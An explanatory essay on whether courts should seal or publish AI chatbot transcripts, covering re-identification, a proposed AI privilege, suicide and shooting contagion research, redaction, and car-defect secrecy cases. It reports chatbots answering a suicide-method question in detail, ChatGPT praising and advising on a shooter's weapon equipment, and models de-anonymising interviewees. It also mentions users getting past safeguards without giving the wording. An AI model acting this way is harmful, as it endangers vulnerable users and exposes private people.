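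Chats give anyone trying to identify a user more information than search queries do. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) reports that researchers found full names, addresses and ID numbers in some of 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations, which averaged about 43,000 words each. It also describes a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 English-language conversations, many of which users had made public through ChatGPT's share feature, apparently by accident. Software found more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers in them, and reporters read a random sample of 500. One woman asked for help with a complaint against her husband, who was threatening to kill her and planned to move to Kuwait. The *Post* removed the names, but anyone who knew the couple would recognise them.

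These figures don't show how often such material occurs in ordinary chats, because people chose to create a link to these conversations, which might be blander or longer than average. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 conversations from Google's search results, including confidential contracts and discussions of relationships. The same limitation applies to those. The figures also measure how much sensitive content the chats contain, not how many users a stranger could identify by name.

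Tianshi Li tested the second thing more directly in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026). Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews that an AI system conducted with professionals about their work, with identifying details removed. Li gave interviews with scientists to widely available AI models that could search the web. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific published research, which in some cases identified the scientist. That is a high rate for a method that needs no special skill, but scientists are unusually easy to find because they lists their work online under their own names, while someone discussing a divorce usually has no published account to match.

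Removing more text would help protect privacy, up to a point. OpenAI redacted so much of its first production of the 20 million logs that Wang called it unusable. This closely matches Ohm's trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

The risk also depends on who receives the data. Ohm considered a private release to trusted people less dangerous than publication, and took into account whether the recipients had any motive to identify anyone. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Law that re-identification is "a real worry" in general but that he could not imagine the newspapers' lawyers attempting it. But Techdirt guesses that at least 100 lawyers had access to the files, and thinks a leak is quite possible even if they all mean well.

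De-identification protects people reasonably well from careless readers but poorly from a determined searcher. Few readers of a bulk sample under a protective order will be determined to identify anyone. Relying on de-identification for a public archive would be much riskier, because anyone could download the files and try.

### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman has proposed a stronger protection, which he calls "AI privilege". He compares talking to an AI system to talking to a doctor, lawyer or therapist, whom the law generally can't force to reveal what they were told in confidence. On a podcast in July 2025, he said he thought it was "very screwed up" that OpenAI could have to produce people's most sensitive chats in a lawsuit (quoted in Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

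Courts have not created such a privilege, and so far they have protected only lawyers' material. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI wanted the prompts that the opposing lawyers had used to test ChatGPT. A district judge held that the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking, and protected the ones they had not relied on in their complaint. Another judge reached a similar result in the music publishers' case against Anthropic.

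In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges in New York, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he then gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose users' data to others, including the government. Rakoff also held that the protection for trial preparation did not apply, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to prepare the material. If a chat about a criminal defence isn't privileged, a chat about loneliness is unlikely to be under existing law.

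There is a decent case for a legal privilege covering conversations with chatbots. Many people who use chatbots as therapists do so because they can't afford a human one, and it seems unfair that only those who can pay get to confide safely. A privilege would also restrain police and divorce lawyers, who have nothing to do with product safety.

But several families are suing Altman's company over deaths, and the chats are the main evidence of what its product did. A privilege that the company could invoke would let it withhold that evidence.

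How serious this is depends on who holds the privilege. California's psychotherapist privilege belongs to the patient, and after death to the patient's personal representative. It also has an exception for communications relevant to whether the therapist breached a duty arising from the relationship. A chatbot privilege with the same rules would let the Raines use their son's chats against OpenAI. It might also stop OpenAI from quoting the chats in its defence if his parents had not put them at issue.

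If chats with an AI were privileged, a user's victims would have more trouble getting them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man shot and killed by a police officer sued and sought the notes of her counselling sessions. The Supreme Court recognised a federal psychotherapist privilege and held that the family could not have the notes. The families in Tumbler Ridge would be in much the same position with the shooter's chats, unless the law included an exception for harm to others. It would also be hard to justify giving OpenAI a therapist's confidentiality while it denies having a therapist's duty to warn.

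A privilege controlled by the user would address most of Altman's stated concern if it applied against the police and other outsiders but lapsed whenever the company's own conduct was in dispute. Because of that exception, it would not help OpenAI as a defendant.

### Would people stop confiding?

The argument for any such privilege assumes that people will keep their troubles to themselves if a court might read about them later. The justices in *Jaffee* relied on this assumption when they reasoned that "the mere possibility of disclosure" might keep patients from speaking freely. They concluded that the privilege deprived courts of little evidence, because most of it would never exist without the privilege.

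This doesn't describe chatbots very well, because their users have never had a privilege and there is an enormous amount of evidence. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email or social media posts. Yet nearly half said they had discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third their personal finances.

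The survey can't show what these people would do if courts released transcripts every month. Some of them may have confided only because they assumed that nobody would ever look. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Jon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that Wikipedia readers viewed fewer articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. A court order covering one dead user's chats is a much narrower threat than mass surveillance, but a frightened teenager may not see the difference. It would do real harm if even a few people in crisis stopped talking to anyone, and less harm if they talked to a person instead. Nobody seems to have measured how often either would happen.

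This argument is less credible from an AI company that already lets outsiders read users' chats. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360. No court has found these allegations to be true.

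The news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies, in an operation known internally as Project Lily. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors don't get usernames, but they may see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes suggests where the person lives and what they have used the chatbot for. OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see the conversations, but warns in its documentation that the filter can make mistakes and miss unusual identifiers.

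Consent is the most disputed part. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer until after the story appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers, but said it does so only for users who have switched the setting on. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. In Europe, OpenAI would therefore have this duty even if it showed that its contractors can't identify anyone.

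Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI misled users about who read their conversations, those users could still have privacy to protect, because being misled about one group of readers doesn't mean they agreed to another. But OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the conversations stayed confidential after hundreds of contractors read them, yet would stop being confidential if read by a few lawyers whom a judge can punish for a leak.

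## Can publishing a transcript cause further harm?

A published transcript might lead a vulnerable reader to copy a suicide or an attack, give someone working instructions for causing harm, or show how to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Nobody seems to have studied what happens when courts publish chat logs, so the evidence on imitation comes from news coverage. That evidence gives judges a good reason to remove certain passages, but a fairly poor reason to seal whole transcripts.

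Withholding a transcript to prevent further harm protects strangers who might read it later, unlike withholding it for privacy or trade secrets, so consent doesn't settle whether to publish. Adam Raine's parents can agree to publish their son's chats, but their consent doesn't cover the risk to another unhappy 16-year-old who reads them. The argument is also very weak against discovery, where a few lawyers read the transcript under a protective order.

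### Imitation after news of a suicide

Researchers call a rise in suicides after publicity about a suicide the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe whose hero kills himself. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) gives the best estimate of its size, pooling studies that compared deaths before and after media reports. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 18%. The 14 studies behind that figure typically followed deaths for four weeks. When reports gave the method, suicides by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

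Before-and-after studies can't prove that the coverage caused the deaths. The results also varied a lot between studies, and the pattern of published results suggested that some studies finding no effect were never published, which would make 13% too high. The figure for methods is harder to attribute to other causes, because a recession or a bad winter would not obviously lead people to use the method in the news.

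For general reporting on suicide, the same researchers found no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with 0.2% more deaths, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is only mildly reassuring, because it rests on five studies that mostly counted deaths over a day or so and mixed harmful stories with helpful ones. Some stories seem to help. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) advises journalists that accounts of people overcoming a suicidal crisis can lead to fewer suicides.

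Young people may be at particular risk. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide, and that younger people reacted more strongly.

Suicide-reporting guidelines ask journalists to leave out methods and locations, avoid simple explanations, keep the story off the front page and say where readers can find help. They have changed newspaper coverage at least somewhat. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from 11 countries and found that reports were 33% more likely to omit the method after guidelines came out. It is unclear whether this saved lives, because only three studies counted deaths, and their combined result was compatible with anything from 16% fewer suicides to 11%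 more.

### From news stories to chat logs

The advice most relevant to court exhibits concerns inquests. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British and Irish helpline charity Samaritans, notes that a coroner needs explicit detail that is "often inappropriate for a wider audience". The charity also tells journalists to avoid quoting suicide notes "or similar messages", because readers may identify with the person who died. That advice applies to a teenager's last conversation with a chatbot, which is similar to a suicide note.

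Courts can't rely on newspapers to follow that advice. Scotti Requena and colleagues found that after guidelines appeared, reports left out the details of suicide notes no more often than before, and perhaps slightly less often. A judge who releases a transcript should assume that someone will print the most painful lines.

The 13% figure doesn't carry over to transcripts, though. It applies to the deaths of famous people, which millions heard about within hours, and most people in incident transcripts were unknown until they died. Few people will read a thousand-page exhibit, so most of the danger comes from the excerpts in the news. But a chat log is far longer and more intimate than a news story, and half of it consists of replies that may have persuaded one person that death was reasonable and might persuade another. Nobody has tested this, and doing so ethically would be hard.

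Mestas and Arendt (2024), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, group the recommendations for reporting suicide under four headings: method, location, prominence, and how strongly the story invites readers to identify with the person who died. A court can quickly redact methods and locations, and editors control prominence. Identification is harder to limit because it comes from the whole conversation, including the person's age, loneliness, jokes and family quarrels, and redacting all of that would leave very little of the transcript.

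### Imitation after mass shootings

Researchers disagree much more about attacks. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to American data in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely. They estimated that a mass killing with firearms leads on average to 0.30 further ones and a school shooting to 0.22, and that the effect lasts about 13 days. They found no significant effect for shootings that killed three people or fewer, which are more common and less sensational. That difference is consistent with the theory that news coverage spreads the idea, but they didn't measure coverage.

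According to The Trace (2023), criminologist James Alan Fox objects that attacks can cluster for other reasons, such as the economy or the fact that school shootings happen only when school is in session. Towers and colleagues had allowed for seasonal patterns, so the school calendar is not a strong objection to their result, but other outside influences might be. When Fox and four co-authors measured coverage directly in 2021, they found no evidence that it caused further shootings.

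Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, reached the opposite conclusion with a cleverer test of cause. They used days when disasters abroad, which are unrelated to US shootings, pushed shootings off the evening news. Comparing against those days, they found that more coverage led to more shootings over the next four to ten days. Their data cover one television programme for three and a half years. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* also linked online coverage to later shootings, but its method could not capture the influence of social networks, where excerpts from an attacker's chats would probably spread.

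Studies of national rates can miss an effect on a few individuals. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* follows what happened after a gunman killed worshippers in Pittsburgh in 2018. One later attacker named him five times in a manifesto, and another wrote his name on a gun. These men might have attacked someone anyway, but they clearly paid attention to him. Unlike a manifesto, an attacker's chat log probably wasn't written for an audience. If courts regularly published such logs, future attackers might start writing theirs to be read by the public.

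Mohiyeddini (2026) argues in *When severe violence becomes a script* that a resemblance between two crimes is poor evidence that one inspired the other. In 2002 a Texas jury convicted Andrea Yates of murdering her children after an expert testified that a television drama had recently shown a similar crime. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed the conviction. Mohiyeddini also cites research suggesting that offenders take instructions from the media more than motives. If that is right, redacting the practical details from an attacker's transcript would remove much of the danger of publishing it.

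### Instructions, and ways around the safeguards

Practical details, like the weapons guidance that Judge Corley let the parties black out, are the easiest to justify removing. Usable steps are a big help to a reader who already wants to hurt someone, and the public gains very little from seeing them. The main risk is that a company could stretch "dangerous content" to cover replies that are merely embarrassing, such as one that flatters a violent user but offers no practical help. The test should be whether the passage would help someone carry out the act, and an independent expert can assess that better than the company or, probably, the judge.

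Wording that gets past a safeguard is a different problem, because the company may be able to fix the safeguard. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days before they publish. Lawsuits are much slower. Almost ten months passed between the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Corley's ruling. A judge could ask the company to test the wording on its current models and report the result under oath. There is less reason to hide wording that no longer works. If it still works, the judge should redact it, but the public has a strong interest in knowing that the company hasn't fixed the problem.

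Even after a fix, the same wording might work on a competitor's chatbot or on a downloaded model that its developer can't recall. A court can allow for this by removing the exact words and describing the technique in general terms.

### What a redacted transcript still shows

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he means to kill himself that night, and asks about a method. The chatbot sympathises, answers in detail, and then gives him a helpline number. A court replaces the method and the detailed answer with the label "question about a suicide method, answered in detail". A reader can still see that the user stated his intention, that the chatbot answered anyway, and that it offered help in the same message. If he had given similar warnings on 20 earlier days, the reader can see those too.

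A redacted transcript still contains most of what the public would want to know. Readers could count the offers of help and compare their total with the company's. They could also see whether the chatbot changed the subject after an offer or continued as before. Staff notes and safety flags, if a court releases them, should contain few instructions, so redaction would remove little of the evidence that someone ignored a warning.

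According to The Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* reported in November that ChatGPT had praised a piece of weapon equipment the Tumbler Ridge shooter made and later advised her on improving it. A court could redact the details of the equipment and the advice from the transcript, but leave in the praise and the fact that ChatGPT gave advice.

Redaction removes some evidence about fault. Readers can't tell whether a removed answer was vague or precise, or whether the user needed one attempt or 50 to get past a safeguard. It would help if an expert labelled each removed answer as general, specific or usable, and stated how many times the user tried.

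The conflict is harder to resolve for passages in which a chatbot makes death sound peaceful or heroic. They contain no instructions, and they are the best evidence that the system encouraged a suicide, but guidelines on reporting suicide warn against this kind of language. A court could publish the chatbot's replies in full and summarise the user's final messages, which most resemble a suicide note. The company could then fairly complain that readers were seeing its product's words without the context. Where the lawsuit is about the replies, publishing both sides of the exchange seems right, with a crisis line's number (988 in the United States) at the top of the document.

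Keeping transcripts secret also has risks. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, cautions that less coverage doesn't simply mean less harm, because communities struggle to respond to a problem they don't know about. *Teen killed himself after ‘months of encouragement from ChatGPT’, lawsuit claims* (Booth, 2025) reported that after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and quoted his chats, the company promised under-18s better protection when conversations turn to sensitive or risky subjects. The lawsuit might have produced that promise without the publicity, but parents who read the quotations could act on them without waiting for the company.

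### Comparing four remedies

| Remedy | What the public can read | What the public can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing everything | The parties' own descriptions | Whether either side is telling the truth about the conversation |
| Redacting passages | Most of the conversation, with labelled gaps | Whether the missing passages were dangerous, and how detailed they were |
| Releasing a neutral summary | Someone else's account of the conversation | The tone, the gradual changes, and whatever the writer left out |
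| Supervised reading | The conclusions of the people allowed to read it | Whether those people read it correctly |

Sealing an entire transcript prevents less harm than it might seem to, because the death has usually been in the news already, often with quotations from the complaint, and that coverage stays public. A company asking a federal court in California to seal a transcript would also have to support its claims of harm with facts. The research evidence that describing methods can cause harm is much stronger than the evidence that publishing transcripts in general can.

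A neutral summary works well for facts that someone can count, such as refusals or referrals to a helpline, but badly for flattery. "The chatbot expressed support for the user's plans" could describe a kind remark about a job application or months of agreeing that the user's family was plotting against him. A neutral author is also hard to find, because both sides in these cases accuse each other of selecting material misleadingly. A court could appoint someone, but readers would still have to trust that person's choices.

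Supervised reading lets approved people read the full transcript in a secure room or on a locked computer, without making copies. It suits suicide researchers and safety engineers, who may need the passages that redaction removes. It does little to help a parent decide whether to let a child use the product. It can also amount to sealing the transcript if the company chooses the readers or can veto what they publish.

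Redaction with labels is the best default for a transcript that a court will release, because it lets the public check the most. The person who writes the labels can abuse them, but supervised reading can correct for that. An expert who works for neither side could compare each redacted passage with its label and tell the judge which redactions hide something merely embarrassing.

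## What did secrecy hide in lawsuits over cars?

Secrecy mostly hid test results. General Motors had crash tests suggesting that stronger roofs protect people in rollovers, and Goodyear had tests in which a tyre it sold for motorhomes became unusually hot at highway speeds. Some lawyers for injured people obtained these results, but court orders stopped them from telling regulators or the public. Chat logs have appeared in court for only a few years, so the car cases better show what happens when secrecy lasts for decades.

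### How a defect survives dozens of lawsuits

A manufacturer can keep a defect out of public view for years without breaking any rule. It usually goes something like this:

1. Someone hurt in a crash sues and asks for the manufacturer's internal tests. The company won't produce them without a protective order, and the plaintiff's lawyer agrees to one.
2. The company marks nearly everything confidential. The lawyer may discuss the tests with expert witnesses and others working on the case, but not with a safety agency or a reporter.
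3. The company settles before trial, and anything the lawyers filed under seal stays sealed.
4. The lawyer returns or destroys the documents if the protective order requires it, as many do.
5. The same part injures someone else. That person hires a different lawyer, who has to start again, possibly without knowing which tests exist.

Everyone involved has a decent reason to go along with secrecy. In a Reuters investigation republished by Claims Journal, plaintiffs' lawyers said their first duty is to clients who often can't wait while lawyers argue over what the public may see. The lawyers also get paid only when a case settles or succeeds. Judges want to keep cases moving, and nobody in the courtroom represents the people who will be in later crashes.

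### General Motors roofs

In 1990 Robbie Lambert, who was 18, fell asleep at the wheel of his Chevrolet Blazer. It left the road and flipped, and the roof crumpled inward. He lost the use of his arms and legs, even though he was wearing a seatbelt. Hundreds of other people sued GM over roofs they said were too weak. GM always answered that roof strength made little difference.

Ten years later Lambert's lawyer, Michael Piuze, asked a researcher, Paula Lawlor, to go through GM's internal documents. She found results from the 1980s showing that people wearing seatbelts were likely to be hurt less badly in a rollover if the vehicle had a stronger roof. The evidence helped persuade a jury to award Lambert $15.4 million in 2001, but only a small fraction of it came out at trial. Dozens of other lawyers had seen much of the same material over the previous decade and accepted the secrecy. Piuze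 didn't challenge the protective order either. "I had a lot of clients to satisfy," he told Reuters.

Donald Friedman, a former GM engineer, analysed the company's crash tests as an expert witness in a case that ended in an $8.8 million verdict, and then wanted them made public. A lawyer tried to get them released, but after nearly a year of briefs and hearings, the judge refused in 1993 because the tests were of value to GM's competitors. The judge even kept sealed about ten exhibits that lawyers had cited openly at the trial. The commercial reason had some merit, since crash tests are expensive and a rival could have saved money by reading GM's, but the rival would have learned how to protect its own customers.

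The most important records concerned rollover tests on Chevrolet Malibus. GM's engineers published summaries of the tests in 1985 and 1990. Carmakers cited the summaries in court as proof that roof strength didn't matter, and used them to persuade the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, to leave its 1971 roof standard alone. Meanwhile GM kept marking the film, data and detailed analysis confidential. OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge case is likewise a company's own reading of the evidence, and outsiders have no way to check it.

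Lawlor got her chance with the case of Bing Lin Duan, who suffered fatal head injuries in 1999 when his family's rented van rolled four times and the roof caved in by ten inches. By then she knew exactly which records to request from GM, and that some had already been exhibits in other trials. In 2004 Duan's lawyer, Garo Mardirossian, asked the court to let him share the records with NHTSA and safety advocates. He argued that documents 15 to 40 years old no longer had commercial value, and Judge Mel Red Recana agreed. The two sides settled while the jury was still deliberating, but Lawlor kept her copies and later carried more than 1,000 pages to NHTSA in Washington.

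Mardirossian estimated the cost of the challenge at about $100,000 in staff time. A family with one claim has little reason to spend that much to inform other people about their cars' roofs.

In 2009 NHTSA doubled its roof-strength standard, so that a roof must withstand three times the vehicle's empty weight. Every new passenger vehicle sold in the United States has had to comply since September 2016. The agency estimated that the change would prevent 135 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries a year.

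The released records may have made the standard stronger or brought it forward, but nobody can show that they caused it. NHTSA was already asking for comments on a stronger standard when Lawlor joined the Duan case, and Public Citizen and other advocacy groups were pushing for one. When Reuters asked about her documents, the agency said only that information from private lawsuits was an important resource.

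Stronger roofs could probably have saved only a small part of the more than 5,000 people wearing seatbelts who died in GM rollovers during the decade before Lawlor found the tests. Those deaths average about 500 a year for one manufacturer, while NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 135 lives a year across all makes. By that estimate, delaying the standard by three years would eventually result in about 400 more deaths.

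The lawsuits against GM also don't quite fit the five steps. Lawyers around the country sent Lawlor documents they had obtained in their own cases, so a new plaintiff with the right contacts could start with evidence from earlier lawsuits. The secrecy was much more effective at keeping information from regulators and car buyers than from the people suing.

### The Goodyear G159

Secrecy also hurt people who sued over Goodyear's G159 tyre. Goodyear designed the tyre for delivery trucks but also sold it for motorhomes, which people drive for hours at highway speeds. In 2003 the Haeger family's motorhome swerved off the road and flipped. The family sued Goodyear, blaming the tyre, and repeatedly asked for the company's internal tests. They settled after years of slow and partial answers.

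Some months later, their lawyer learned that in a different G159 lawsuit Goodyear had disclosed test results showing that the tyre got unusually hot at highway speeds. A federal judge found that Goodyear had acted in bad faith and ordered it to pay the family $2.7 million in legal fees. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the award back, because a judge using this power to award fees may make a party pay only the fees that its misconduct caused.

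The Haegers had settled without knowing how strong their case was. If the lawyers in the other lawsuit had been free to publish the tests, Goodyear could hardly have withheld them from the next family. Open records help plaintiffs notice when a company withholds evidence in discovery, because they can compare what it produces with what it produced before.

NHTSA began investigating the G159 tyre in December 2017, after a judge allowed the release of Goodyear records that protective orders and settlements had kept from the agency. It linked the tyre to crashes that killed eight people and injured 69 between 1998 and 2015. Goodyear recalled about 173,000 of the tyres in June 2022 while denying that they were defective. It had stopped making them in 2003, so few can have still been on the road.

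Judges have also sealed evidence about products other than cars. Beginning in the early 1980s, one judge after another sealed evidence that the trigger of Remington's Model 700 hunting rifle could misfire, according to the journalists Levine and Girion. In 2014 a judge in Missouri refused to seal the evidence, and the documents showed that the company had known about the problem since the late 1940s. By 2014, nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the trigger. Levine and Girion also found sealed health and safety evidence in about half of the largest federal product cases.

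### Chrysler's power modules

The GM records became public because one lawyer was willing to pay for the legal fight to release them. The Ninth Circuit's 2016 *Chrysler* decision made such fights easier to win, at least for documents that have been filed in court.

The lawsuit concerned an electrical unit called the Totally Integrated Power Module, which Chrysler installed in some Dodge Durangos and Jeep Grand Cherokees. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC* (2018), owners alleged that the vehicles stalled at high speed, that fuel pumps wouldn't turn off, and that horns and wipers came on by themselves. In 2014 the owners asked for a preliminary injunction, an order made before the case is decided, that would have required Chrysler to warn customers. The trial judge denied the motion. He sealed the supporting documents under the lower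 standard because he didn't think a ruling on the motion could finally settle any issue.

The appeals court thought this made public access depend on a technicality. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC*, Judge John Owens (2016) pointed out that an exhibit would be presumed open if a lawyer attached it to a motion for summary judgment, but not to a request for an injunction. A motion to punish a party would count as decisive if it asked the court to dismiss that party's case, but not if it asked for slightly less. The presumption would then not cover most of what happens in a lawsuit. The majority therefore looked at how closely a motion relates to the merits.

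Owens kept an earlier GM case's exception for discovery disputes. In that case, the *Los Angeles Times* sought confidential information about GM's settlements, and a trial judge unsealed it. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2002 because the plaintiffs had attached the information only to a motion about discovery misconduct.

Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented. In earlier cases, the court had drawn a clear line between motions that could decide a case and motions that couldn't, and she thought three judges had no power to replace it with a test she compared to an ink blot. She also said Chrysler had handed over 86,000 documents without a struggle because it trusted the protective order. Future litigants, she wrote, would have to go through discovery "cautiously and belligerently".

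Owens replied that trial judges had already disagreed about injunction motions, so Chrysler could never have been sure of secrecy. Judges could also punish a lawyer who filed a baseless motion just to make documents public. William Sessions, the third judge on the panel, would have ruled against Chrysler even under Ikuta's approach. He reasoned that a warning to customers can't be taken back, so a ruling on a motion for one settles something permanently.

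Chrysler was still able to protect its engineering secrets under the higher standard, which answers some of Ikuta's worry. The company filed public versions of the disputed exhibits with limited redactions, according to the trial court's later order in *Peter Velasco et al v. Chrysler Group LLC*. The judge examined 20 exhibits in private and let Chrysler withhold trade secrets and personal contact details, including instructions for building parts and the precise tests the parts had to pass. The Ninth Circuit upheld those redactions in 2018. There doesn't seem to be good evidence on whether companies now fight harder over discovery.

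The owners and Chrysler had meanwhile settled, and the judge entered final judgment 16 days after the 2016 decision. After that, neither side had much reason to care about the sealed exhibits. The dispute continued only because the Center for Auto Safety, which had no claim for money, wanted to read them.

### What Congress changed after the Firestone deaths

A court can unseal only documents that someone has filed in a lawsuit. After a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres, Congress tried to get warnings to NHTSA without relying on the courts.

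In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could separate at speed. The American regulator, NHTSA, eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths. People had been suing over the tyres through much of the 1990s, and Ford had replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling NHTSA.

The TREAD Act, which became law that November, requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety campaigns in other countries. It also led to an early-warning system under which large manufacturers must regularly send the agency the claims they receive about deaths and injuries. They must also send counts of property damage claims, customer complaints, warranty repairs and field reports (accounts of problems from dealers and the company's own staff).

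This partly breaks the cycle of secret settlements. A company has to report a death claim when it receives it, so settling later doesn't remove the claim from the count. NHTSA may see 30 claims about the same tyre when each of the 30 lawyers knows of only one. But the count doesn't include the company's test results, and NHTSA still has to notice the pattern and ask for them.

The next dispute was over who else could see the reports. In 2003 NHTSA decided to keep whole categories of them confidential, including warranty claims, customer complaints and field reports, because it said releasing them would help competitors. Public Citizen sued, and in 2006 Judge Richard Leon told the agency to reconsider (Reporters Committee, *Tire Safety Data Should Be Public, Judge Says*, 2006). Tyre makers went further than NHTSA, arguing that the TREAD Act exempted all early-warning data from the Freedom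 of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2008.

NHTSA had by then adopted its main confidential categories again. Reports of deaths and injuries are generally public, while complaints, warranty claims and field reports are not. The confidential categories are the ones most likely to give a warning before anyone dies. Manufacturers reasonably object that rivals could learn from warranty figures which suppliers and parts to avoid, but buyers would like to know roughly the same thing.

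### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The data that a driver-assistance system records before a crash is a car's closest equivalent to a chat transcript. It shows what the system did moment by moment, and the manufacturer may hold the only complete copy.

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

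The car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Tesla's server confirmed receipt. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the server's copy as well. About two months after the crash, a Florida police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

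For years Tesla said it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police, and Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because the unit could update itself and destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of its contents instead, and within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

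Both sides then claimed that the snapshot helped them. The jury saw a video in which the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planned a path straight through the parked vehicle. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs said it proved that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. A car going 62 miles per hour covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so Tesla's reading seems a bit generous, although a driver watching the road might have seen the danger sooner than the car did. Without the snapshot, the jury couldn't have weighed either account properly.

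In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom had not found enough evidence that Tesla withheld the data on purpose, but she made it pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

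Tesla has appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The coalition objects to punishing a carmaker for not adopting features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after the July briefs.

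The public knows all this because the plaintiffs refused to settle. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon said they had turned down a confidential offer of "a lot of money." Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial.

The plaintiffs were also lucky that the evidence sat on a chip in a police store. A family suing over a chatbot may have no such chip. If the user's chats exist only on the company's servers and the company says it can't find them, an outside hacker won't be able to prove otherwise. Data is also getting harder to recover from cars. Tesla has since tightened its controls, according to greentheonly, who says he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

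### Blacked-out crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes that happen during or shortly after use of a driver-assistance system. The agency publishes the reports, but Tesla asks it to black out much of what they contain. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a crash that killed a local school board member. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but the details were redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla had blacked out the reasons. Readers can learn from such reports that a system was on, but not what the company thinks went wrong.

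The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing details. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington largely accepted this argument for the hardware and software versions and for the narratives, which describe each crash in words. The judge found that NHTSA had not yet justified hiding the conditions in which Tesla designed its system to operate, or the information that other manufacturers had reported.

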